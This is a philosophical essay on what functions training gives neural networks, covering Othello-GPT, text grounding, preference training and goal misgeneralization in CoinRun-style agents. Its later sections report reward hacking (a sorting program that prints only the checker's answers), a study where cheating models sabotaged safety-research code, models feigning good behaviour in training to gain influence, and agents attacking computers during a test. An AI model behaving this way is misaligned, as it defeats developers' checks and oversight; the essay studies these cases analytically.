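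Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that training can give a language model functions besides predicting words. Some people conclude that prediction is all a model does. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan calls this an engineering fact, though he adds that prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model hasn't seen before. Grzankowski and his coauthors reply that we could just as well say a model only multiplies numbers. We call it a predictor because training adjusted those numbers according to how well it predicted words. But if that history makes the model a predictor, further training to answer questions can make it a question answerer too. They also imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict words, so this fact alone can't explain why the first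 can say who pitched well in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg.

Grzankowski and colleagues draw their main comparison with the "gene's eye view" of evolution, popularized by Richard Dawkins, which holds that natural selection acts only on genes. The philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, which interact with the world in ways that affect which replicators get copied. Genes are replicators and organisms are interactors, and biologists need both to explain evolution. Grzankowski and colleagues compare predicting single words to copying genes, and sentences and paragraphs to the larger units that genes build.

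The comparison fits prediction training less well than the later stages. An organism survives or dies as a whole, but prediction training scores each word separately and never scores a paragraph the model has written. Grzankowski and colleagues also describe a simple learner that tries responses at random and strengthens the successful ones. That learner is more like a model in the later stages, which score the model's own answers.

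Biology provides a good reply to the "only prediction" view. Natural selection depends on how many offspring organisms leave, but we don't say that every organ's only function is to produce offspring. The heart's function is to pump blood and the kidneys' is to filter it, because that is how each helped organisms survive and reproduce. Similarly, although training scores only word predictions, part of a model could have the function of keeping track of something else, if that is how it helped the model predict words.

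### A board made from lists of moves

The best-known evidence that prediction training can produce such a part comes from the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, which they called Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3". It learned to give high probabilities to legal moves without being given the rules or a description of the board, and Othello has far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all. Li's team then trained probes to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes were wrong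 1.7 per cent of the time, or about one square per board.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network itself uses a representation of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the probe might be computing the board from a list of moves encoded in the network's activity, using rules the probe learned in its own training. To rule this out, researchers alter the activity so that it encodes a different board and check whether the network's predicted moves change to match.

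We can see what to look for by working through a simple case. Suppose Black opens with F5. Black now has discs on E4, D5, E5 and F5, and White has one on D4. White can legally reply with D6, F4 or F6. Suppose we then alter the network's activity so that it encodes the disc on E4 as white:

| Board encoded in the activity | White's legal moves |
|---|---|
| E4 is black | D6, F4, F6 |
| E4 is white | C6, D6, E6, F6, G6 |

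If the network relies on the encoded board, it should now also predict C6, E6 and G6 and stop predicting F4. It can't have learned these replies by memorizing games, because the second board never occurs in a game. After the first move, Black always has four discs and White has one.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and his colleagues found that Othello-GPT encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), when the researchers flipped a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the network's activity, its predictions changed in ways that fitted the altered board.

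This experiment establishes a causal-role function. It is weaker evidence about why the encoding developed, but the use of "mine" and "yours" is a clue. Black and white would describe the board just as well, but whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player moving, so "mine" and "yours" let the same rule work for both players. We should expect this if the encoding developed because it helped to predict moves. A stronger test would train a second network on lists in which the next move doesn't depend on the board, and check whether it still develops the encoding.

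If the encoding developed because it helped, then it has the function of tracking the board, even though training scored only moves. The function probably doesn't extend to every fact about the board, because training could reward tracking a disc only if that disc affected which moves appeared in the lists, either immediately or later in the game.

### Whether text is enough

Othello is an unusually easy case because the list of moves completely determines the board. Ordinary text doesn't determine the world this way. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that nobody could learn what words mean from text alone. They imagine two people on separate islands who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. The octopus may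 send a suitable reply to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and can't connect the signal with one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can do better than this argument implies. The published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for an inner state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They argue that the information can come through other people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we have heard or read about it. On their view, information can reach a language model in the same way, through what people have written.

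Williams doubts that the chain is reliable enough, because people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary. The word "coconut" in a text is a poor sign that a coconut is near the writer. This objection is good if the model's state is supposed to mean that a coconut is present, but it matters less for lasting facts. People who write about Paris and Lyon leave clues about how far apart the cities are, wherever the writers are. Williams himself describes work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from the internal activity of language models.

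Carrying the information is the easier condition to meet. The other is that the state developed because of the information it carries. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text prediction can favour such states, because people can describe the same situation in a huge number of ways. Working out the situation and predicting from it takes up less of a model's capacity than memorising what follows each description.

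A state that tracks the situation saves space only if the model can use it for many different predictions, so the argument needs that assumption too. Suppose there are 10 situations, that texts describe each in 1,000 different wordings, and that each text then answers one of 50 questions about the situation. A model that stored every combination separately would need 500,000 entries. A model that worked out the situation first would need 10,000 entries to link wordings to situations and another 500 to link situations and questions to answers. But if there were only one question, storing every combination would take 10,000 entries and working out the situation first would take 10,010, so having many wordings isn't enough to save space.

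Even then, the state tracks the situation that the text describes, which may be fictional or false. A model that predicts detective stories needs to keep track of who has the knife, even though the knife is fictional. Facts about the real world help with prediction only when they influence what people write, as the location of Canberra does.

Models trained on text respond to colour words in a pattern that partly matches how similar the colours look, so "violet" and "purple", for example, might produce similar activity. Because such matches between a system and the world are very common and many are accidental, Williams counts a match as a representation only if it explains the system's success. A rat's brain contains cells that become active in particular places, and the pattern of connections between them matches the layout of those places. This match is a good candidate for a representation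 because the rat seems to use it to plan routes.

On Williams's approach, a model's training history determines what counts as success. If training scored only the next word, the pattern of activity for colour words may succeed because it matches how people use those words. The colours would explain that usage, but the model's success would depend more directly on the words. Coelho Mollo and Millière deal with this by distinguishing a model's proximate function, which is to predict words, from possible ultimate functions, such as describing the world accurately. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't show that prediction training alone produces any ultimate functions. In a blog post written after their paper came out in 2026, they say that they make this part of the argument "more tentatively" and that it is most plausible for subjects with strict rules, such as board games.

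A prompt can also set a task that training never included. Given several colour words with the numbers computers use to display those colours, a model may supply suitable numbers for a new word, although its weights haven't changed. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the model in effect searches for the task that fits the examples, and that the resulting patterns of activity may have a function outside language. Nothing scores these patterns while the model is running, so they can't get a function from feedback on this prompt. But if training gave the model the function of continuing whatever pattern the examples set, the patterns of activity could have a derived function, like the chameleon's new colour.

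### Words that already have functions

We could also look for functions in the words a model produces instead of its inner states. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that to find out whether a model's words mean anything, we should use theories of what gives meaning to words, not thoughts. Words belong to a public language that existed before the model. On Gareth Evans's theory of names, for instance, some people keep a name in use because they know its bearer, and others can use the name by relying on them. Grindrod thinks a language model can use names in the second way but not the first.

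He also applies Millikan's theory that people keep using a word because its past uses helped both speakers and hearers. "Rain" remains in English because people have used it to tell each other about rain. When a language model prints "rain", it reproduces a word that already has this function, whether or not any state inside the model tracks the weather. But if an ant crawling on a beach happens to trace the shape of a sentence, the line has no such function because it isn't a copy of earlier sentences.

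*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends the opposite view, arguing that the same expression can have many interpretations, that only a speaker's intentions and other attitudes can settle which one is right, and that language models lack the necessary attitudes. A defender of Grindrod could reply that a word's public function at least narrows down the interpretations. But even if Grindrod is right, we can learn little from his argument about what training selects for, because the word "rain" also has its usual function in a photocopied weather report, and the photocopier hasn't learned anything about rain.

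### Matching people's preferences

The next stage of training seems more likely to give the network functions that concern the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine developers who ask judges to compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. An inner state that carries information about the world can now persist because it helps the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world.

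They don't think the model has to be accurate for this to work. A state selected for carrying information about capital cities can have that function and still lead to a wrong answer. They argue that helpfulness and harmlessness also concern the world, since advice about a leaking tap is helpful only if it would help stop a real leak.

Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, as InstructGPT's did. If we treat the judges' preferences as a reward, the best balance between reward and penalty is given by

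new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / strength of penalty)

In the Australia example, the old odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" are 4 to 1. If "Canberra" earns 1 point more and the penalty strength is 0.5, the new odds are about 4 × 7.4, or 30 to 1. The probability of "Canberra" rises from 0.8 to about 0.97. Preference training rewards this level of confidence, which prediction training penalised.

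However, judges can be wrong, as SmartCredit's assessors were. If most judges believed that Sydney was the capital, training would favour "Sydney". When judges can easily look up the answer to a question, they usually prefer an answer because it is true. For a difficult question about medicine or law, they may prefer an answer because it is clear and confident. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects in which the training emphasised accuracy. The claim should probably also be limited to subjects in which the judges could recognise an accurate answer.

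### Earning reward for results

Developers can avoid relying on judges when a program is able to check the result. The multiplication problem 17 × 24 shows how the standard of success changes from one stage to the next:

| Stage | What the score depends on | What does well |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The next word of an existing text | Whatever number the text gives |
| Preferences | Which answer people choose | A number that people believe is right, clearly explained |
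| Checkable results | Whether the answer passes the check | 408, however the model reached it |

At the last stage, a persuasive explanation that ends with the wrong answer, 406, receives no reward. If an inner state tracks a partial result such as 17 × 20 = 340, training can strengthen that state because 340 is correct, whatever anyone believes. For arithmetic, this stage therefore provides a stronger case than either earlier stage for a function that concerns something other than text.

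Like the photographs of cows on grass, the check covers only part of what the developer wants. If a program has to sort any list of names but the check tests only three lists, a model could earn the full reward by writing a program that just prints those three lists in sorted order.

Some recent systems learn from results outside a computer. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training combines images and language with records of a robot's movements. They write that at least some inner states in such systems develop because they help to choose actions that bring about a certain result in the world. Attaching a robot to a trained language model wouldn't have this effect, because the model's inner states would still have the same history. They warn that states shaped in these ways may track features for which people have no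 concept. A state that reliably helps a robot grip cups might track some mixture of shape, shine and angle, and "cup" would then be only a rough description of what it is for.

### What becomes of the earlier functions

Grzankowski and colleagues use two household products to explain how later training can change a language model's function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to drive water out of machinery. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to make it lubricate better. They conclude that Play-Doh is a toy, while WD-40 isn't really a lubricant. Language models are like Play-Doh because developers later adjust them to answer questions.

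This is a good argument that later training can add functions, but it doesn't show whether the old ones survive, which may vary between parts of the same model. For example, a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects lowered the loss in prediction training, and people also prefer grammatical answers. If a step of preference training damaged the circuit, later steps would tend to repair it, so the circuit keeps its old function and now persists for a second reason.

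A state that distinguishes careful writers from careless ones is more like Play-Doh. During prediction training, it helped the model predict "Canberra" from careful writers and "Sydney" from some careless ones. Judges always want "Canberra", so preference training may connect the model's answers to whatever it has learned about careful writers. Preference training would then be recruiting, in Dretske's sense, an indicator that prediction training had already built. The state would now help produce true answers, though it might do so by tracking what a careful writer would say.

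Preference training works against the tendency to say "Sydney", but it doesn't have to remove it. The old odds are still a factor in the formula for the new odds, and the reward only outweighs them. The tendency may even remain useful, for example when someone asks for a scene in which a tourist gets the capital wrong. But the formula describes an ideal result, and real training can also damage what the model learned earlier. *Predicting vs. Acting* found a lasting loss of predictive ability in chatbots, which suggests that some of the earlier functions are no longer intact.

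Some parts may neither help nor hinder at the later stages. If only recent selection counts toward function, these parts have become vestiges. How recently a part was selected depends on how the developers trained the model. OpenAI trained one version of InstructGPT on people's preferences and on ordinary text prediction at the same time, so parts that helped only with prediction were still under selection at the end. To find such parts in a finished model, researchers could disable a circuit and measure the effects on prediction and reward separately. If the model got worse at predicting old newspapers but its answers earned as much reward as before, the circuit is probably there because of prediction training alone.

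## Goal misgeneralization as a gap between trained function and behaviour

In new circumstances, a trained system may perform badly, or it may stay competent but pursue an outcome other than the one its training rewarded. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralization. The standard example is a video-game agent that earned all its rewards by collecting coins and later ran past them. We know exactly what training rewarded and what the agent did afterwards, so we can ask what each theory of function implies about the mismatch.

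### A coin that moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test whether agents could cope with levels they hadn't played before. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the only reward comes from reaching the coin. A program can generate any number of different levels, but the coin is always at the far right.

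In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random place the character could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles and got to the end, but they generally ignored the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, so the raw score can overstate how much an agent pursues the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a simple program that only moved right got it in 55.50 per cent. They thought the small advantage could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and other hazards. On one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with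 the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agents with one that could not see the coin, and found that theirs missed it less often, so their agents may not have been completely indifferent to it.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more reliably in the test, and more such levels helped further. Agents lost no reward by ignoring the coin in the original training, and they would have lost very little after this change. If 2 per cent of coins are elsewhere, an agent that gets every coin at the end of a level and 59 per cent of the others gets 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.59, or 99.2 per cent, of all the coins.

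Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also found that more varied training prevents the problem in CoinRun. In the recordings on their page *coinrun videos*, an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins throughout the level.

Two per cent is not a safe amount of variety for every game. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three similar games in which a mouse moves around a maze. In one, the mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of training levels. The figure was similar in a game with keys and chests, but 1 per cent was enough in a game where the cheese usually lies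 on a dish.

Their explanation starts from the fact that training rarely finds exactly the best policy. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and lies outside the corner in a share α of the levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then falls short of the best possible average reward by at most α. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, it can stop at this one when α ≤ ε. The proof shows that training may produce a corner-seeking mouse, but not how likely this is.

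Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy, training more often on levels where the agent scores far below the best possible score. This shortfall is called regret. Regret is zero for a corner-seeking mouse when the cheese is in the corner and high when it is elsewhere, so selecting for high regret picks out the levels that expose the mistake. In the corner game, this worked even when only 1 per cent of the generated levels had the cheese outside the corner. But the method depends on a good estimate of the best possible score, and in the keys game one version did worse than ordinary training. It also can't select revealing levels if none are generated.

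### An agent that followed the wrong guide

Langosco and colleagues designed their experiment to produce goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues found a case in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. This agent moves around a three-dimensional landscape and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It receives a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

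Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. Its inputs included the rewards it had just received, so it had enough information to detect the mistake. Ideally, it would have followed the partner to the first wrong sphere, received a penalty and started exploring.

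They also flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck. They count this as a failure of capability, because the agent no longer did anything competently. Neither test damaged the agent, so whether a system fails competently doesn't tell us whether something in it has broken.

### Whether anything in the agent failed

There are at least three ways to describe what happened in CoinRun:

| Description | What the agent's running was for | What went wrong when the coin moved |
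|---|---|---|
| The agent malfunctioned | Getting the coin | Something in the agent was faulty |
| Conditions had changed | Getting the coin | Running right no longer led to the coin |
| The agent did its job | Reaching the end | Nothing |

The claim that the agent malfunctioned is hard to defend. If we put the coin back at the end of the level, the same agent collects it. Its weights have not changed since training, and they closely resemble those of the earlier versions that earned the rewards. If we damaged the weights so that the character ran into monsters on ordinary levels, selected-effects theorists could call that a malfunction, because the agent would have lost an ability that its predecessors had. The agent lost no such ability when the coin moved. One could also call the agent defective from the start, in the sense that a car is defective if its brakes work only on dry roads.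 But that sense depends on the car's makers and drivers wanting it to stop in the rain too, not on the car's own history.

Millikan's theory supports the claim that the agent has the function of getting the coin and fails because conditions are not Normal, meaning they differ from those in which running right used to succeed. Earlier runs to the right earned a reward only because the coin was at the end. When the coin is somewhere else, a run can fail without a malfunction, just as most sperm fail to fertilize an egg without malfunctioning. Shea's account also supports the claim, because feedback from getting coins made the running stable.

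Neander's approach gives more support to the claim that the agent did its job. She holds that selection can't favour a sensitivity that a system never had, and Langosco and colleagues found some evidence that their network hardly responded to the coin. The network had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and helped to train the actor. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, adding or removing a coin made no clear difference to the critic's estimates. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, with or without a coin. If the actor was equally insensitive to the coin, no part of the network had the function of finding coins.

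But training never rewarded reaching the end in itself. If the experimenters had removed the coins and continued training, nothing would have reinforced the habit of running right. The habit persisted because it led to the end of the level and so to the coin. As with Neander's antelopes, every step in the chain contributed to selection, so it seems arbitrary to say that the function stops at reaching the end.

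Cummins's theory doesn't settle the matter, because we have to choose which ability to explain. A unit that detects monsters contributes to the agent's ability to reach the end of every level, and to its ability to get the coin when the coin is there. When the coin is moved, the unit still helps the agent reach the end, but the agent may no longer have an ability to get the coin.

The answer most plausibly depends on which item we mean. The units that push the character to the right may have done what they are for, while the run as a whole failed to do what runs were for. Similarly, when someone has lost a lot of blood, their circulation can fail to deliver enough oxygen even though their heart is pumping normally.

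### What evidence could tell the descriptions apart

To check for a malfunction, we could test the agent on ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end, and compare it with copies saved during training. Collecting coins less reliably than the earlier copies would suggest a fault. If the agent performed as well as before, the moved coins would better explain its behaviour.

It is harder to decide whether the running was for getting the coin or for reaching the end. The experiment with 2 per cent of coins in random places shows that when the coin is not at the end of a training level, feedback favours getting the coin. But the original training had no such levels, so a rule of seeking the coin and a rule of seeking the end would have had equal losses. A proprietary method from Armstrong and colleagues' company compared the training levels with some unlabelled new ones and produced two possible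 goals, getting the coin and going to the right. A person then had only to make a single choice between them.

We could also test whether any part of the network detects coins by painting the coin out of ordinary levels and seeing whether the actor's moves change. If they didn't, it would be very hard to claim that part of the actor was for finding coins. If the character hesitated near the end of the level, some part of the network probably did respond to coins. That part might have failed on the new levels because it had only learned to recognise a coin next to a wall, or because a tendency to run right outweighed it. Either way, we could say that a coin-finding part had failed in unusual conditions, which we can't say if no such part exists.

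After these tests, everyone can accept that running right led to the end of the level, that reaching the end led to the coin, and that the coin produced the reward. The remaining disagreement would be philosophical, about which of these effects to call the function.

### Objectives inside and outside the model

Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the one the designers want, the one they use to build the system (the "blueprint"), and the one that best describes how the system behaves. AI researchers call a gap between the first two outer misalignment, and a gap between the last two inner misalignment. In CoinRun, the blueprint was right, because the reward came only from the coin. The agent's behaviour didn't match the blueprint, so this was inner misalignment.

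The word "inner" can suggest that the network stores a description of the wrong goal. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described one such possibility, which they called mesa-optimization. A trained model might itself search for ways to achieve an objective that it represents explicitly, as a chess program searches for moves that lead to good positions, and this objective might differ from the one used to train it. Langosco and colleagues, as well as Shah and colleagues, point out that goal misgeneralization can happen without anything like this.

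One of the CoinRun experiments suggests that the agent had no single stored objective. The researchers let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. If the actor had pursued the same objective, the character should have stopped there, but it went through the wall in all 114 cases. "Move right" describes the actor's behaviour well, "get to the wall" fits the critic better, and "get the coin" fits neither the actor nor the critic.

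Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to test for goals without looking inside the network. They estimate whether an agent's path more likely came from a system pursuing a goal or from one following a fixed rule about what to do when it faces a wall or an empty square. In a simple grid, the test gave a probability of over 0.99 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for the path of an agent that moved at random unless it met the familiar route. The researchers had written the rules that produced these paths, so the results don't show that the test works on complicated networks. The test also can't show what function a system has, because two systems can take the same path for different historical reasons.

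Even if we found an explicit objective inside a network, we would still have to ask what it was for. Suppose a CoinRun agent contained a description of the end of the level and searched for ways to get there. Training would have kept this search because it led to coins. The search's target would then be the end of the level, but its function would be to get coins.

Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that a reinforcement learner need not aim at reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the resulting system may pursue something quite different. The agent with the wrong guide, for example, received penalties as part of its input and kept doing what led to them. Similarly, hearts are a product of natural selection but don't aim at offspring. Turner's argument is compatible with the claim that training gives networks functions, and with some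 systems coming to aim at reward.

Goal misgeneralization is more awkward for Butlin, who ties a reinforcement learner's goal to the feedback that its learning promotes. On his account, the CoinRun agent presumably has the goal of getting the reward for the coin and is bad at pursuing it when the coin moves. That description is coherent, but someone relying on it would expect the agent to turn back for a coin it had passed. Saying that the agent heads for the end of the level predicts its behaviour much better.

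### The taste for sugar

Langosco and colleagues compare their agents with people, who usually care more about goals such as food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. They expect training to favour a proxy that is easier to learn than the intended objective or that brings feedback more often. For example, a meal brings feedback within minutes, but a diet's effect on someone's ability to raise children takes years to show.

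People probably like sweet food because sweet things such as ripe fruit provided energy for most of human history. A drink with an artificial sweetener tastes sweet but provides almost none. On Millikan's theory, the taste has the function of leading us to energy, and it fails here because conditions have changed, not because the tongue is defective. On Neander's theory, the taste receptors have performed their function, because they have detected the kind of molecule they respond to.

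An artificially sweetened drink is a more accurate comparison for CoinRun than an ordinary sugary drink, although people mention the sugary drink more often. The agent reaches the end of the level and finds no coin, just as someone who drinks the artificially sweetened version gets sweetness without energy. A sugary drink does supply energy, so the taste for sugar still leads the drinker to what it led to in the past, and the harm comes from having too much.

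### Functions that conflict

Learning can complicate the case of sugar. Suppose someone learns to reach for sweetened drinks so often that they skip proper meals. On Garson's theory, the responsible part of the brain may have an evolved function of getting food and a newer function of getting the drink. Fagerberg objects that a single effect could then be both a function and a malfunction of the same part. The older theory also allows a part to have two functions and fail at one of them, but on Garson's theory the part may fail at one *by* performing the other. She takes this as a sign that evolution and learning produce different kinds of function, which a single definition shouldn't cover.

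Garson accepts such conflicts and gives another example: an antibody that evolved to attack foreign particles but has been selected, during one person's life, to attack healthy tissue. He compares his theory to a theory of belief that allows people to have contradictory beliefs, and few would consider that a defect in the theory. He also points out that Millikan's theory allows conflicts. For example, the words "pass the salt" have the direct function of getting someone to pass the salt, but a speaker who uses them sarcastically may give them an opposing derived function.

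This problem arises for systems trained in several stages, but not for the original CoinRun agents, which went through only one kind of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of these agents to find a second object, and tested all of them in mazes containing two objects. They compared 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects. The agents often remained attracted to the colour or shape of their first goal, even when the second goal had neither.

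If one of these agents learned to find red crosses and then black rings, and it now heads for the cross in a maze that contains both, it has succeeded by the standard of the first stage and failed by the standard of the second. If only recent selection counts, as Godfrey-Smith and Griffiths hold, we can drop the first standard, and the attraction to crosses is a vestige. Otherwise both standards apply. This is harmless as long as we say which stage we mean, but the question of whether the agent has malfunctioned may have no single answer. Fagerberg's objection is therefore most serious for people who want to use functions to decide whether something has malfunctioned, as doctors do when they decide whether a patient has a disorder.

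### Cheating on the test

In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the agent learned something else. Developers of language models often have the opposite problem, reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward in a way nobody intended. One example is the model whose sorting program just prints the answers to the checker's three lists. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats a wrongly specified goal and goal misgeneralization as separate problems that can occur together. It also suggests that tampering with the reward can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

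On a selected-effects theory, if training strengthened the model's tendency to print the answers because doing so satisfied the checker, then the function of that behaviour is to satisfy the checker. The model hasn't malfunctioned, and conditions haven't changed, so it has failed only by the developers' standard. A gap between trained function and behaviour appears later if the model behaves in new ways in situations without a checker.

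In late 2025, Anthropic published a study of this kind of spread, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned reward. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in other tests, for example by sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

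This result matters for theories of function because both versions of the model earned their rewards by the same kind of cheating but behaved very differently in other situations. If we describe the function of the cheating by the effect that training rewarded, its function in both versions was to pass the check. One could instead say that the functions differed, since one model learned to follow permission and the other to break a rule. But it would have been hard to work out this difference from the rewards alone.

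Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris give a general reason for this in *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* (2025). They argue that training strengthens a motivation to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, so very different motivations can be strengthened equally. A model might care about reward itself, behave well in training to gain influence later, or have a mixture of narrower motivations that together produce the rewarded behaviour. Their argument applies the problem of the coin and the end of the level to systems that may be able to reason about their own training.

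A recent incident shows how hard it can be to tell such motivations apart. In July 2026, AI agents taking a test attacked another organisation's computers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers. Training might have led them to care about scores for their own sake, or taught them that finding out how a task is scored helps them complete it. In either case, an interest in scoring could have had a function in training, and the attack would not by itself show that something in the agents had malfunctioned.

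### What a function can predict

The CoinRun agent's training history gives us a reason to count a missed coin as a failure. To predict that the agent will miss the coin, we need to know what it is now disposed to do when the coin isn't at the end of the level.

A simple description of its dispositions can be very informative. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that an agent would choose object A over object B with probability

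1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, B over C 73 per cent of the time, and A over C 88 per cent of the time. The researchers tested the scores by calculating them from three quarters of the pairs. For about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never offered them a choice between two goals.

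Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line was in the way, so colour mattered more than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape tended to matter more than colour. In both cases, training had rewarded agents for finding an object with a certain colour and a certain shape, so knowing what was rewarded isn't enough to tell which of the two an agent should follow when it has to choose.

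Training history can still help predict behaviour if we use more than the list of what was rewarded. Brown and Young built a model that tracks a few quantities through the stages of training, such as how strongly an agent is attracted to each colour and shape. They report that it predicts agents' choices well, even for kinds of training they hadn't used to fit it. Older theories of animal learning partly inspired their model, and a simplified version of those theories shows why the order of the stages matters.

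Suppose that an agent's attraction to an object is the sum of its attractions to the object's colour and shape, and that training raises both by equal amounts until the sum is 1. An agent that trains on red crosses ends up with 0.5 for red and 0.5 for crosses. If it then trains on red rings, it starts with an attraction of 0.5, because it already likes red. Only 0.5 remains to be learned, so red rises to 0.75 and rings get just 0.25. If we reverse the order, rings get 0.5 and crosses get 0.25:

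| Order of training | Attraction to a red cross | Attraction to a red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses, then rings | 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 | 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 |
| Rings, then crosses | 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 | 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 |

Brown and Young found the same kind of effect in their agents. When two goals shared a feature, swapping the training stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. In the simplified model, each agent prefers the object it learned to find first. Training rewarded both agents for finding red crosses and red rings, so it gave them the same functions, and we couldn't predict from those functions which way either agent will turn in a maze that contains both objects.

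## Whether a trained model's functions are its own or its makers'

Engineers choose a network's training examples and loss, and decide when to stop training. People also choose the shape of a can opener, and a can opener is for opening cans only because people want cans opened. If a network's functions depend on its makers in the same way, training is just an indirect way of making a tool.

### What a network can inherit

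On Millikan's theory, a network can have derived functions that come from its makers' purposes. Suppose a company wants to count its herd from aerial photographs, so it runs a training program to make a network that picks out cows. The program gets the herd counted only by making the network, so the network inherits the function of getting the herd counted. The program may also graph the loss for the engineers, but it doesn't do this by making the network, so the network doesn't inherit that function.

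Parts that nobody planned can inherit functions too. The training program's function is to produce whatever weights suit the examples it receives, just as a chameleon's skin produces whatever colour suits the background. Roloff thinks human concepts work this way. Democracy played no part in our evolution, but if we evolved a mechanism that forms a concept of whatever we come across, our concept of democracy has the derived function of collecting information about democracy. By the same reasoning, an unplanned unit that responds to grass could have the derived function of helping to pick out cows.

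Millikan also requires that the producer made the product in roughly the way such producers make things when they succeed, but she doesn't define how close the match must be. Roloff relies on this looseness in a dispute about drugs. Rewarding experiences normally release dopamine, which strengthens the connections behind the behaviour that led to the reward. Some drugs release dopamine without the usual experience, and Garson and David Papineau concluded that the resulting connections have no derived functions. Roloff replies that they do, because the process is close enough to the normal one. He adds that the learning mechanism isn't broken, any more than a coffee machine is broken when it has run out of coffee.

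If he is right, a game-playing network could have the derived function of reaching the exit even though a faulty counter gave it points for bumping into a wall. This is plausible when the fault is small. But if the company accidentally trained its cow detector only on photographs of ships, it would be odd to insist that the resulting network was for finding cows. Millikan's condition doesn't determine where between these cases the inheritance stops.

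### Circuits that nobody asked for

The designer of a can opener knows why it has a toothed wheel. But nobody who trained the modular addition network decided that it should represent numbers as points on circles, and Nanda and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the network to discover that it did.

In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, Nanay (2006) points out that a feature derives from something when that thing is enough to explain it, not when it merely helps to explain it. His shirt is white partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but its colour doesn't derive from his care. A corkscrew's function does derive from its designer, because the design is enough to explain that function.

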